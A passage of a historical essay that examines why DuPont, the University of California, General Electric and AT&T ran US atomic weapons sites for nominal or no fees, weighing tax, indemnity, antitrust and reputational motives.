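The fees at Oak Ridge give a second estimate of what DuPont gave up. A design fee of half of one per cent on a $350 million plant would have been $1.75 million. Two years of operation at Tennessee Eastman's rate would have added about $2 million, and DuPont would also have earned a fee for construction. On these assumptions, the total would have been $4 million or $5 million, compared with about $10 million at the average rate for Navy construction.

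DuPont would have lost most of this money to tax. In 1942 Congress raised the excess-profits tax, which fell on earnings above a company's normal peacetime level, to 90 per cent. A tenth of the tax was refundable after the war. If the tax had applied to all of a $10 million fee, DuPont would have paid $9 million, recovered $900,000 later and kept $1.9 million. On a fee of $5 million, it would have kept less than $1 million.

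A 1942 law also let the government reopen war contracts and recover profits it considered excessive. A large fee might therefore have led to another public argument about DuPont's profits, followed by an order to return some of them.

DuPont earned more than $200 million from 1942 to 1945, and even the larger after-tax figure, $1.9 million, is less than one per cent of that. Refusing a profit therefore let the company remove the most obvious ground for a new scandal at very little cost to its shareholders. The same tax rules applied to companies that kept their fees, so taxes do not explain why DuPont behaved differently. But they make it less plausible that the refusal was a great sacrifice, and they mean that a fairly modest concern about reputation would have been enough to motivate it.

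### A claim to protection from loss

Carpenter's August 1945 letter also gives a more businesslike explanation. He wrote that because DuPont had waived profit and patents, it had felt justified in asking for full protection from loss. On this account, the government took on DuPont's possible losses in exchange for the waiver.

Carpenter told Groueff much the same thing twenty years later. He recalled planning with communities up to about 100 miles from Hanford for a quick evacuation if the chain reaction got out of control, as well as a scheme for driving the workers off the site. He thought about 50,000 people were there at the time. He described the possible losses as "cataclysmic" and said that, without protection, they "could have wiped out the entire company".

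It made sense for a firm in this position to give up a few million dollars to strengthen its claim to an unlimited indemnity. Critics could later have described an ordinary fee, earned without risk, as private profit at public expense.

The weakness of this explanation is that DuPont may not have needed to give up anything to get the indemnity. Carpenter said that the government was "very glad to assume" the risk. If Kellex or Tennessee Eastman received similar protection and an ordinary fee, DuPont did not obtain the indemnity by waiving its profit, and the waiver would have served mainly to make the indemnity look fair.

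DuPont refused the fee a few months before Roosevelt initialled the letter about the hazards. This timing is consistent with a bargain, but also with DuPont refusing the fee for other reasons and later finding the refusal useful. In 1965, Carpenter said only that the company thought the refusal "could have some bearing" on the terms.

The one-dollar fee may also have made it easier for DuPont to leave Hanford after the war. By taking no profit, DuPont presented the work as a temporary duty and earned nothing from it that its managers might later want to protect.

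### The antitrust cases

The government was prosecuting DuPont while asking for its help. In 1942 grand juries indicted the company and other firms over alleged price-fixing in dyes and acrylic plastics. In January 1944, while DuPont was building Hanford, the Justice Department sued it over its agreements with Imperial Chemical Industries, the largest British chemical company. The department accused the two firms of dividing world markets, partly by exchanging patents and technical knowledge.

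People in charge of the atomic project took an interest in DuPont's wartime disputes with the Justice Department. The Department of Energy notes that documents about the disputes survive in the Manhattan District's records, in the files of two aides to the Secretary of War. DuPont's executives may have hoped that refusing a profit would improve the company's standing in Washington.

DuPont did not need to give up a profit to get help with its antitrust suits. In March 1942 Roosevelt had approved a procedure that let the War and Navy Departments ask to postpone antitrust cases that would interfere with war production, and companies charging an ordinary fee could benefit from it. If DuPont did expect more lenient treatment in return for the dollar contract, the suit of January 1944 suggests that it did not get it.

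The antitrust cases explain DuPont's refusal of patents better than its refusal of a fee. The prosecutors objected to large chemical companies using patents to control whole industries, and private control of atomic energy would have given them a striking new example. DuPont therefore had a good legal reason to make sure it owned no patents from Hanford. A fee of several million dollars would have made little difference to a monopoly case.

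DuPont's lawyers may well have thought this way, but none of Carpenter's statements about the fee mentions antitrust. In 1950 TIME listed the antitrust suits among the reasons DuPont was reluctant to do more atomic work. By then TIME counted three suits attempting to break up the company, so its explanation reflects a later stage of the conflict and is poor evidence of what DuPont's executives thought in 1942.

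### Skills and standing

A company might also work without profit to learn a new technology before its competitors. This is fairly common in business, where firms accept a bad first contract because they expect better ones to follow. DuPont did gain experience at Hanford, and Crawford Greenewalt, a leading figure in the project, later became its president.

DuPont's behaviour does not fit this explanation, however. It did not try to get the contract, keep whatever patents it could or stay after the war, as a company that wanted to enter the atomic business would have done. According to Carpenter, General Electric was "very anxious to take over" at Hanford, while DuPont wanted to get out entirely. General Electric made generators and other equipment for power stations, so it could see a future market in reactors, whereas DuPont's main interests were in chemicals.

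The plutonium work also took chemists and engineers away from research that DuPont probably valued more, the search for another product as successful as nylon. The company had introduced nylon in the late 1930s, and Irénée du Pont Jr., a member of the founding family, called it the biggest moneymaker DuPont had ever seen. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him describing the company's research centre, which had grown enormously after nylon, as a "great hiring ground for the Manhattan Project".

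DuPont gained standing because the public learned in August 1945 that it had helped build the bomb and had made no profit from it. But this gain came from repairing the company's name, so it is part of the reputational explanation.

### Where the historical accounts differ

The only reason the Department of Energy gives for the one-dollar fee is that DuPont's leaders feared new accusations of war profiteering. The Hagley archive gives the same reason but also states that DuPont joined the project "solely for patriotic reasons". Both statements can be true if patriotism explains why DuPont took part and fear of accusations explains the fee. Hagley's wording on the fee is so close to the Department's that the two accounts should probably count as one judgement.

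According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, DuPont feared scandal even before it took the job. Its reasons for hesitating included its bad experience after the First World War, the danger of an accident and the likelihood of failure. Groves overcame this hesitation by appealing to patriotism, and DuPont then insisted on the one-dollar fee.

This version fits Carpenter's recollections somewhat better. In this version, refusing profit was a condition that made an unwelcome job acceptable, much like the indemnity and the right to leave. This also explains why DuPont could take ordinary fees for powder and uranium processing, where it had fewer objections to overcome. DuPont went to Hanford out of patriotism, and it most likely limited its fee to a dollar so that it could later prove it had not done the work for money.

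## How did the University of California run Los Alamos without profit?

The University of California agreed to run Los Alamos before its president or governing board, the Regents, knew that the laboratory would design atomic bombs. The government repaid the university's costs and added an allowance for overhead, but paid no fee. These were the usual terms for universities doing war research, so the Regents, unlike DuPont, did not have to turn down a profit. The Regents expected to stop running the laboratory when the war ended, but they were still renewing the contract more than forty years later.

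### How the university got the contract

The university was already doing much war research by 1943, mainly because of Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) describes how Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory developed the magnetic method of separating uranium that Tennessee Eastman later used at Y-12. The university also ran a naval research laboratory in San Diego with about 600 employees. It did this work for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that managed the atomic project before the Army took over.

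Los Alamos grew out of the work of another Berkeley physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in 1942 was coordinating research on the design of a bomb. His experimenters were at universities across the country and could not discuss their results by telephone because the work was secret. According to the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory, the project's leaders had decided by October to bring the work together in one place. Groves chose Oppenheimer as director, and in November they picked an isolated school on a mesa in New Mexico as the site.

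Groves wanted a military laboratory, but some of the physicists Oppenheimer was recruiting would only work for a civilian project. The university contract was a compromise. In a letter of 25 February 1943, Groves and James Conant, a senior OSRD official, told Oppenheimer that the staff would be civilians at first. Once large and dangerous experiments began, no earlier than January 1944, the scientists would become commissioned officers. Robert Bacher, one of the leading physicists, submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day of the change, but the Army never made the change.

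*Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012) says the university agreed to run Los Alamos in December 1942, at the insistence of Oppenheimer and Lawrence. Seidel puts the negotiations in early 1943. On 23 January the OSRD proposed a contract for "certain investigations" under Oppenheimer, with $150,000 for the first seven months of 1943. Groves and Oppenheimer met Robert Underhill, the Regents' secretary and the university's finance officer, on 13 February, and Underhill accepted the job a week later in a New York hotel. Both accounts could be right if the university agreed informally in December and Underhill settled the terms in February. The final contract, W-7405-eng-36, was with the Army and dates from 15 April. Seidel thinks it was an afterthought because the government had already chosen the site, the director and much of the equipment.

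Underhill had to judge the risks with very little information. Officials told him the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. They did not tell him or the Regents its purpose, and the Army admitted to him that it was in New Mexico only because he had to buy insurance for it. In November 1943 Lawrence came to his office, locked the door, drew the curtains and told him about the bomb, but Underhill could not tell the Regents. Wellerstein explains that Lawrence hoped Underhill, who was careful with money, would work faster if he knew how important the project was. Robert Sproul, the university's president, knew so little that he got into trouble for speculating in public about a death ray.

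### What the university did at Los Alamos

The university employed and paid the civilian staff, bought equipment and supplies, and arranged insurance. Oppenheimer directed the research, and the Army controlled the site and its security. Because of secrecy, the university had no representative at Los Alamos with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's. Oppenheimer belonged to the university's faculty, but he worked under Groves, who had chosen him.

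Secrecy complicated insurance for Underhill as much as it had for DuPont. In early 1944 Groves was still telling Oppenheimer by teletype which hazards he could mention to Underhill. These included radiation, high explosives, and toxic materials such as uranium and hydrofluoric acid.

DuPont had insisted on complete control of the work at Hanford, while at Los Alamos the University of California supplied a business office, some of its professors and its name. Seidel, who worked at Los Alamos, concluded that the university had operated the laboratory "only nominally" and had not directed its work in any meaningful way. Los Alamos is therefore limited as evidence about the effects of giving up profit, because the administrators who agreed to work without a fee made few of the laboratory's important decisions.

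### What the government paid

Groves and Conant wrote that the terms would be essentially those of an ordinary OSRD contract, so the government would repay the university's costs and contribute to its overhead. The overhead charge on the university's OSRD contracts started at 50 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in the spring of 1942. Some Regents with experience in business and law worried that the new rate was too low and said that no corporation would dare to accept it.

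According to Seidel, an accounting study showed that the overhead payments exceeded the university's expected costs by $2.5 million. The university could count half of this surplus as payments to its pension system, and it returned the other half to the government.

Some of the surplus may well have come from Los Alamos. Seidel mentions the surplus while discussing the OSRD contracts, but the early ones were much too small to produce it. Two 1941 contracts for plutonium research, for example, were worth $2,000 and $21,500. To collect $2.5 million in overhead at 30 per cent, the university would have needed more than $8 million in chargeable costs, and still more to cover its real overhead as well. Only its largest wartime jobs, such as uranium separation, the San Diego laboratory and Los Alamos, were on that scale.

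A percentage overhead rate could easily overpay a university for running a laboratory like Los Alamos. On a campus, overhead helps pay for buildings, heating, libraries and administrators. At Los Alamos the Army provided the site and the buildings, so the university's extra costs were mostly for accountants, buyers and payroll clerks. Suppose a university receives 30 per cent overhead on $5 million of laboratory costs and spends $1 million on administration. It receives $1.5 million and has $500,000 left over. If the laboratory doubles in size and administrative costs rise to only $1.5 million, the surplus grows to $1.5 million.

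The university kept $1.25 million for pensions and gave back the other half, much as DuPont gave back its unspent allowances. If the money it kept paid for the pensions of people who worked on the contracts, it covered a real cost of employing them. If the money strengthened the pension fund in general, the university benefited, because it could later contribute less from its own budget.

### The management allowance in the 1980s

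By the 1980s the university was running three laboratories for the Department of Energy, which had inherited them from the AEC. These were Los Alamos, Lawrence's old laboratory at Berkeley, and a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, founded in 1952. The General Accounting Office (GAO 1994) reported that the university received a management allowance of $12 million to $13 million a year for all three between 1987 and 1992. That was equal to only about half of one per cent of the roughly $2.5 billion the laboratories spent in 1993.

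Of this allowance, $8 million was for the university's overhead, which was probably close to the true cost. Under the contracts that followed, the government paid $6 million for overhead and also reimbursed the expenses of a new office to oversee the laboratories, about $3.3 million in its first year.

The rest of the allowance, which rose from $4 million to $5 million a year, was closer to a fee. The university could spend it on "complementary and beneficial" activities, including equipment and facilities for visiting scientists and graduate students, and on closer supervision of the laboratories. Some of these activities also helped the government, but a research university would want them for its own purposes too.

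The university had other ways to gain. The auditors found that it leased 58 vehicles to the government for about $600,000 more than the government's own leasing service would have charged. One van cost $439 a month instead of $151. The university also charged $70 a month per vehicle for administration, mostly for sending the bills.

Pensions may have been worth much more. Before October 1992 the contracts set no limit on what the government paid into the university's retirement plan for about 18,300 laboratory employees, according to GAO. The plan had enough money to cover its obligations by 1986, but GAO's *DOE Management* (1994) found that the Regents kept requiring employer contributions until November 1990. If average pay was $40,000, which is an assumption, each contribution of one per cent of pay would have cost the government about $7 million a year, more than half of the management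 allowance. The university could not spend this money freely, but a larger pension surplus reduced what it might have to pay later.

The university also leased the land under the Berkeley laboratory to the government for a nominal rent, typically one dollar for fifty years. Federal negotiators later used an estimate that comparable land would rent for about $36 million a year. The allowance looks small by comparison, though the university's professors and students benefited from having a federal laboratory on their campus.

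The university took no profit but still benefited financially. It kept up to $1.25 million of the wartime surplus, and in the 1980s it had several million dollars a year for research activities it chose, plus whatever it gained from the pension contributions.

### Why the university agreed

Wartime duty best explains the university's decision in 1943. Seidel thinks patriotism, not profit, led Lawrence and other professors to offer their services through the university. The administrators could see the contract as more war research, since its terms were familiar and the laboratory was supposed to be small and temporary. They also depended on their own professors to tell them whether the work was proper and important, because the Army would not. They found it hard to refuse Lawrence, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1939.

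Groves told Sproul that the contract was the best solution to the crucial problem of recruiting scientists. Most good scientists already had important war work, and as civilians they could choose their jobs. They were more likely to move to New Mexico for a university than for the Army or a company. The university's name thus helped the government, which may have gained more from it than the university did.

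Prestige cannot have been a strong motive in 1943, because the university could not tell anyone what it was doing. The government kept the name of Los Alamos's contractor secret until September 1945.

### Why the university stayed

As early as March 1944, Underhill told Oppenheimer to plan for a "tapering off" of the project. After the war Nichols told the university to prepare to end the contract by March 1946, but Congress was still arguing about the new Atomic Energy Commission, and the Army kept asking for more time. The Regents then announced that they wanted to hand over the laboratory around October 1946. Sproul said he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", but that he wanted "to keep Lawrence as close to Atomic Energy as I can".

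These two wishes soon conflicted. After the AEC took over, Underhill gave notice that the university would leave on 30 June 1947. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, replied that the university was "uniquely qualified" to run Los Alamos and asked for another year. Underhill reluctantly agreed. He wrote to the laboratory's director, whom Groves had appointed without consulting the university, that "we are definitely in our last year of this operation".

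That autumn Lawrence needed the AEC's support for the Bevatron, a giant $9.6 million particle accelerator he wanted to build at Berkeley. The AEC had set aside $15 million for accelerators, but it put off a decision so that Brookhaven, a new federal laboratory in New York State, could submit a competing proposal. Underhill told Sproul that the Regents had always wanted to be rid of Los Alamos but might now cooperate, "particularly if it would assist" in getting the Bevatron financed. In January 1948 Wilson told Sproul that the university would simply act as the AEC's agent at Los Alamos. Lawrence, who went on to get his accelerator, said he was heartily in favour.

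Underhill's letter is strong evidence because he connected the two decisions at the time and in private, but it does not prove that the AEC made one a condition of the other. He also expected a summons to the White House, where officials would press the university to stay, and he doubted that it could refuse. Even so, the Bevatron cost about as much as the $10 million fee that DuPont may have given up at Hanford. The university did not own Los Alamos or profit from it, but running the laboratory helped it get a scientific instrument it could not easily have afforded.

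Pelfrey (2018), in *History's Coils*, writes that Sproul agreed in 1947 to a five-year extension and compared it to an engagement that either party could break off. The letters Seidel quotes show the two sides still bargaining in January 1948, so the extension probably came slightly later than Pelfrey suggests. The university renewed the contract in 1952, the year it also took on Livermore, and usually every five years after that.

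### How its sacrifice differed from DuPont's

DuPont's managers gave up money that would otherwise have belonged to their shareholders. The University of California could have used a fee for salaries or new buildings, and as a public institution it would not have lost most of the money to tax, as DuPont would have. But it had no shareholders expecting a profit, so no owner could complain that the Regents had failed to ask for one.

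A fee would also have been small. At the average rate on the Navy's construction contracts, it would have come to about $213,000 a year on the $7.5 million annual budget that officials described to Underhill. The fee could have grown as the laboratory expanded to many times its planned size, but the Manhattan District's research contracts with universities normally carried no fee.

For this reason, the university's lack of profit is much weaker evidence of its motives than DuPont's one-dollar fee is of DuPont's. Giving up a fee is evidence of motive when an organisation with different motives would have taken one. Kellex and Tennessee Eastman took ordinary fees for similar work, so DuPont's choice set it apart. A university would have signed a contract without a fee whether it was motivated by patriotism, ambition or simply a wish to please Lawrence.

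The lack of a fee also had little effect on how long each organisation stayed. DuPont had no business reason to stay at Hanford, but the University of California stayed at Los Alamos because its most important scientist still needed the AEC.

The university's sacrifices were mostly non-financial. Running Los Alamos took up its administrators' time and tied an institution devoted to open research to secret weapons work. Many of its professors came to think that the university was sacrificing too much.

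### Contract terms that limited federal control

The university obtained unusual contract terms by arguing that it was performing a public service and was not an ordinary contractor. Under "mutuality" clauses, the Department of Energy needed the university's agreement to change a laboratory's policies or procedures, unless a law or presidential order required the change. In 1990 the department's inspector general counted 21 standard clauses that the contracts left out or altered.

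The university also had exceptional protection from loss. The standard federal contract listed 35 kinds of cost that the government would not repay, but the university's contracts listed only 13, so the government paid for things it would normally refuse, such as interest on debt. The university could avoid liability for some other improper costs by certifying that it had spent the money "in good faith", without having to meet the usual standard of prudent business judgement.

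There was a reasonable case for some of this freedom. Ronald Brady, who later negotiated for the university, argued that the government should decide which weapons it wanted and then let the scientists do the work. Because the university employed the laboratory's staff, the department could not dismiss them for giving Congress unwelcome advice.

But the mutuality clauses also covered purchasing and the care of government property, which had little to do with scientific freedom. According to GAO, the Livermore laboratory and the department argued for more than five years about how many vehicles the laboratory needed. In 1990 the auditors reported that Livermore could not account for about $45 million of government property. The university told the press that it had found 99 per cent of this, but a year later the auditors reported that equipment worth $18.6 million was still missing. The department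 had known for years that the laboratory's property controls were weak, but it could not order the university to correct them.

Working without a fee strengthened the university's bargaining position in these disputes. When the department proposed standard clauses for the 1987 contracts, the university threatened not to renew, and the department backed down. A company that stood to lose a large annual profit would have found it harder to make that threat. In 1990 the university's president again refused standard clauses on costs and property, insisting on a "no-risk, no-reward" arrangement in which the university neither gained nor lost. The department had little money to withhold as a penalty. When it deducted about $595,000 from the management allowance to recover disputed costs, the university sued.

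The threat also worked because the department would have struggled to replace the university quickly. A study the department commissioned in 1990 estimated that a competition to choose a new contractor would take at least two years. A company that was equally hard to replace might have won similar terms while collecting a fee, so the university's bargaining power came only partly from its lack of profit.

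### The faculty's objections and the public-service defence

Professors objected to the laboratories on moral grounds throughout the Cold War. Their first major report came in 1970 from a committee led by Paul Zinner, a political scientist at the university's Davis campus. According to Pelfrey, all but one of its members accepted that a university could properly run weapons laboratories. They objected mainly to how little the university did to manage them, calling the university a "benevolent absentee landlord" and the Regents' role "largely ornamental".

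Zinner and his colleagues argued that the university's failure to lead the laboratories was more troubling than its sponsorship of weapons research. They proposed closer supervision and a gradual shift towards work on energy, disease and the environment. Better management does not answer the objection that a university should not help to make nuclear weapons at all. In 1989 a committee under Malcolm Jendresen, of the San Francisco campus, raised that objection and called on the university to withdraw completely. A faculty poll in 1990 also seems to have gone against the laboratories, because Pelfrey calls a large vote in their favour in 2004 a striking contrast to it.

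David Saxon and David Gardner, the university's presidents from 1975 to 1992, defended the arrangement as a public service. They argued that the President and Congress had to decide whether the country needed nuclear weapons, and that as long as it did, the university could give the laboratories scientific independence and make sure that elected officials received unbiased advice. The Department of Energy accepted part of this argument. It generally paid universities no fee because it believed they ran laboratories mainly to serve the public and had other sources of money for teaching and research.

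The lack of a fee made this defence more believable, because nobody could accuse the university of designing bombs for profit. But the lack of a fee could not settle the moral question, and the Zinner committee's criticism also weakened the university's claim to be providing a service. If the university barely supervised the laboratories, it was lending them its reputation more than its judgement. Underhill had similarly warned Sproul in 1947 that the university was "simply lending a name and holding things together". In 1990, a committee advising the university's president conceded that the university would probably not take on such work if starting afresh.

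By then the department wanted to pay its contractors larger fees to have more influence over them. University officials told the Regents in May 1991 that this was how the government treated a defence contractor. Gardner also told James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, that the university would not compete for the laboratories if the department opened the contracts to other bidders. James Kane, a university official who worked on the laboratories, explained why in a letter that June: "One does not compete to perform a public service". The department did not call for bids. The university signed new contracts in 1992 that included a substantial fee, and it ran Los Alamos alone until June 2006. A company that it owned with three commercial partners then took over, according to *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007).

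## Who worked for a nominal fee after the war, and why did they stop?

AT&T and DuPont each ran an atomic weapons site without profit for about forty years after the war. AT&T managed the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico for no fee, and DuPont returned to atomic work in 1950, again for a fee of one dollar. General Electric, which replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, probably also worked for a nominal fee, though the evidence about its fee is weaker. All three had left by the end of 1993, for different reasons.

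### General Electric at Hanford

When DuPont decided to leave Hanford, Groves considered Monsanto, a chemical company running the research laboratory at Oak Ridge, but it had too few qualified people to take on Hanford as well. He preferred General Electric. The company needed a good deal of persuading because Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy, it was trying to get back to peacetime production, and its executives worried about liability. Carpenter, however, later remembered General Electric as very anxious to take over.

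Charles Wilson, General Electric's president, accepted on 28 May 1946 under conditions much like DuPont's. The government would repay all the company's costs and protect it from the unusual hazards of the work. General Electric could also withdraw if Congress passed an atomic energy law with terms the company considered unacceptable.

General Electric also got a nuclear research laboratory, something DuPont had never wanted. The government agreed to pay for the laboratory, and General Electric would run it in Schenectady, New York, the company's home town. The laboratory, later named Knolls, was supposed to develop atomic power. This gave General Electric, which sold generators and other power-station equipment, a chance to train reactor engineers at public expense.

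In 1951 the AEC extended General Electric's contract for five years, and Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reports that the extension covered both Hanford and the Knolls laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the AEC's official history, some people at the AEC had hoped that Knolls would become a regional centre for reactor development, but it moved towards secret work on submarines. General Electric later became one of the main American builders of civilian power reactors, though it is hard to say how much Knolls contributed to that success.

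Some accounts say General Electric, like DuPont, received a fee of one dollar. Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, a history written for the Sandia laboratory, calls the company's agreement for Hanford and Schenectady a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which could carry a fee of any size. Charles Wilson's known conditions concerned costs, liability and the new law, and did not include refusing a profit. A one-dollar fee is plausible because Knolls gave the company a good reason to take the job without a fee, but the case is too uncertain to support much of an argument about nominal fees.

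General Electric left Hanford in stages and was gone by 1968. The AEC had more plutonium than it needed by then and had begun shutting down reactors in the mid-1960s. It divided General Electric's work among several companies, partly to attract new employers to a region that depended on the plant. The timing suggests that General Electric left a shrinking business. Hanford had no scandal in those years comparable to the one that later surrounded Savannah River.

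### Truman's letter to AT&T

Sandia began in 1945 as Z Division, a branch of Los Alamos that assembled bombs on a military base outside Albuquerque. When AEC officials inspected the weapons sites after taking over, they were shocked to find that the large stockpile they had expected did not exist. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, concluded that the bomb needed redesigning as a practical weapon, and that this would take factory managers as well as scientists.

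The University of California was running Z Division at Sandia under an informal extension of its Los Alamos contract, and wanted to stop. Its Regents argued that a university should have nothing to do with ordnance in peacetime, although they continued to run Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. The senior scientists at Los Alamos also thought Sandia would do better under industrial management.

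The AEC and the armed services asked Mervin Kelly, a senior executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, to study the problem. He came to the same conclusion, and in May 1949 the AEC chose AT&T, the parent of Kelly's own company. AT&T owned most of the country's telephone system. It also owned Bell Laboratories and a manufacturer, Western Electric, so it could take an invention from research to mass production, an ability Sandia lacked.

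AT&T did not act as if it had sought the work, even though Kelly's role looks like a conflict of interest, much as DuPont's did when three of its employees served on the Lewis committee in 1942. The laboratory's own newspaper, Sandia Lab News (1974), concluded from documents of the time that AT&T was "not entirely enthusiastic".

Lilienthal expected reluctance and asked President Harry Truman to write a letter. Truman chose one of several drafts that Lilienthal supplied. On 13 May 1949 Truman (1949) wrote to Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, that the company had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". He sent a similar letter to Oliver Buckley, president of Bell Laboratories, who already knew about the problem because he sat on the AEC's main scientific advisory committee.

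### The antitrust suit

Four months before Truman's letter, the Justice Department had sued AT&T under the Sherman Antitrust Act. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The AEC was asking AT&T to run Sandia because its research, manufacturing and telephone businesses were closely tied, and the Justice Department was trying to break those ties.

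Leroy Wilson raised this problem when Lilienthal and other AEC officials visited him at home on 30 May. According to Furman, he also insisted then that AT&T take no fee or profit. The old "merchants of death" charge could have hurt the company if it had made money from weapons, and it already had a great deal of defence work.

An AEC official reported the next day that AT&T would take the job if the AEC could settle the antitrust question. AEC lawyers met Justice Department officials a week later, and the two sides agreed that the suit was no reason to choose a different contractor. Wilson also wanted a record that the government had approached AT&T, a statement he could give to his stockholders, and a personal explanation to Truman, so that a reporter's question would not catch the President unprepared. He was especially worried that critics would accuse AT&T of using Sandia as a "wedge"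 in the antitrust case.

Wilson formally accepted on 1 July. In his letter he pointed out that the antitrust suit attacked the relationship that made AT&T suitable for the work. This was a sensible warning to the AEC, but it also put into a government file an argument that AT&T could use in its defence.

Some historians have suspected that AT&T took Sandia mainly to improve its position in court. The best evidence is Wilson's note of a conversation in which, he wrote, Lilienthal hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the suit and that the company could carry on as before. But the note is dated 15 August, six weeks after Wilson accepted. Unless he was recording a much earlier conversation, it is better evidence of why AT&T signed the contract in October than of why it agreed in July.

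The government refused AT&T's request to postpone the antitrust suit, though in practice little happened until 1951. In 1956 AT&T accepted a settlement that strictly limited its business but let it keep Western Electric. By then the Defense Department had become its ally in the case. Sandia was only one of AT&T's defence jobs, so it is impossible to say how much Sandia contributed to this result. Even a small contribution would have been worth far more to the company than any fee the AEC was likely to pay.

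Furman gives more weight to AT&T's tradition of public service and thinks the company gained little from Sandia except the government's good will. Sandia published Furman's history while AT&T was managing the laboratory, so this judgement is not entirely independent. The two motives are also hard to separate, because AT&T faced an antitrust case and so had an unusually strong reason to want good will. Wilson's conditions suggest that he took the job out of duty once he was satisfied that it would not hurt AT&T in court, and that he hoped it might help.

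### What AT&T agreed to

The AEC was reluctant to offer a no-fee contract. General James McCormack, who directed its weapons work, later recalled that he had wanted AT&T to take a fee so that the AEC could criticise the company and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Fred Lack, a vice-president of Western Electric, refused, arguing that a company working for nothing should have more freedom in return.

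Lack also objected to the AEC's first draft, which was modeled on its contract with Bendix, the company that made bomb components in Kansas City. The Bendix contract had a long section on which costs the government would repay. Lack thought the whole agreement might fit on one page. The final contract was longer, but it required only that the laboratory follow "good industrial practice". The parties later changed this standard to Western Electric's own practices, so the AEC was in effect judging the company by how it ran its other factories.

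The government promised to repay all of Sandia's costs except in cases of wilful misconduct or bad faith by the senior officers in charge. Most government contractors faced a long list of exceptions. Sandia also paid its bills directly from a government bank account, so AT&T did not have to advance its own money.

The indemnity was equally broad and covered harm caused by the contractor's negligence. Western Electric's chief lawyer worried that the government might pay only up to the amount Congress had already voted for the work, an amount that would have been useless after a large accident. Lindsay Warren, the Comptroller General, ruled in October 1949 that the contract's $10 million spending limit did not apply to the indemnity. His precedents included a 1943 decision on a secret wartime contract with similar terms.

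AT&T distanced itself further from this liability by creating a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, to run the laboratory. Western Electric bought all its shares for $1,000, the legal minimum, and the new company put the money into savings bonds. The government owned the buildings, the equipment and nearly everything else. In 1979 a federal marshal who came to the laboratory on legal business was shown a box containing the corporation's assets, and could hardly believe that the corporation had only a $1,000 bond.

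AT&T took no fee at Sandia, not even a token dollar. This supports the view that DuPont's dollar was a legal precaution and that the government could have made a valid contract without it.

The company sent very few of its own people. When it took over on 1 November 1949, Sandia had 1,742 employees, of whom 14 came from AT&T's companies. Their number rose to about 70 in 1953 and had fallen to 13 by 1987, when the laboratory employed 8,200. But they held many of the top posts, and all nine presidents whom Furman counts came from Bell Laboratories or Western Electric. AT&T supplied experienced managers and could call on specialists from anywhere in its business when Sandia needed them.

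The AEC decided who could patent Sandia's inventions, but AT&T received a non-exclusive licence to use the patents the government owned. The original contract also barred AT&T from benefiting from sales to Sandia, except for communications equipment. These rules removed most of the indirect profits a no-fee contractor might otherwise have made.

### Why AT&T left

AT&T ran Sandia for nearly 44 years, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *About Sandia*, and left in 1993. The obvious explanation for its departure is the break-up of the telephone system. In December 1981 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle a second antitrust case, and the separation took effect in 1984. AT&T now had to compete for customers, having lost the monopoly it had once hoped its defence work would help protect.

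The break-up cannot fully explain why AT&T left, because AT&T stayed at Sandia for more than nine years afterwards. It also kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, so it could still offer Sandia the combination the AEC had wanted in 1949.

At first the break-up even gave AT&T a commercial reason to stay. A contract that took effect in October 1983 lifted the old restriction on sales, so the company could sell products and services to Sandia with the government's approval. By 1988 AT&T was first showing interest in using the laboratory's technology, although the new rules had made little practical difference.

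The break-up most likely weakened AT&T's reasons for doing the work over time. The company had less need for friends in the Defense Department once the antitrust case was over, and now that it faced competition, it had better uses for its managers. The end of the Cold War would also have made it easier to leave, because a president could no longer claim that the country needed AT&T at Sandia as urgently as in 1949.

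### DuPont's second dollar

DuPont went back to atomic work less than four years after leaving Hanford. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The AEC needed more reactors to make plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons.

The AEC approached DuPont in May 1950. According to the Department of Energy, Crawford Greenewalt, now the company's president, would consider the job only if DuPont had full responsibility for designing and building the new plant, and for running it at least at first. He also insisted on a letter from Truman confirming that the project was important to national security. The AEC made its formal request on 12 June. The Savannah River Site's official timeline, *Letter from President Truman*, records that Truman sent a letter asking specifically for DuPont's expertise.

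The AEC suggested Truman's letter to AT&T to persuade a hesitant company, while DuPont demanded one to protect itself. After the Nye hearings, a letter from the President would be the best evidence that DuPont had not sought the work.

In October 1950 Greenewalt wrote to DuPont's 122,000 stockholders that the company had not wanted the job but had taken it after assurances from the highest levels of government. TIME reported that the terms, including the one-dollar fee and the government's ownership of patents, were the same as at Hanford. DuPont built the plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina.

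DuPont seems to have gained little else. It was already a leading builder of reactors and had no interest in selling them. Like AT&T, it faced antitrust suits when it accepted the job. The New York Times columnist Arthur Krock complained that Washington was trying to break up companies it depended on in a crisis. But Greenewalt's known conditions did not include any assurance about the suits, whereas Leroy Wilson had made such an assurance a condition of AT&T's taking Sandia.

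The demand for full responsibility mattered more to DuPont. At Hanford it had needed the University of Chicago's agreement on major technical decisions, but now it had far more experience running production reactors than anyone else. Full control also suited DuPont because its reputation was at stake in the new plant. The company may have expected to hand over the plant once it was working, as the phrase "initial operation" implies, but it renewed the contract every five years and stayed until 1989.

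### Who pays for seventy-five million dollars in severance

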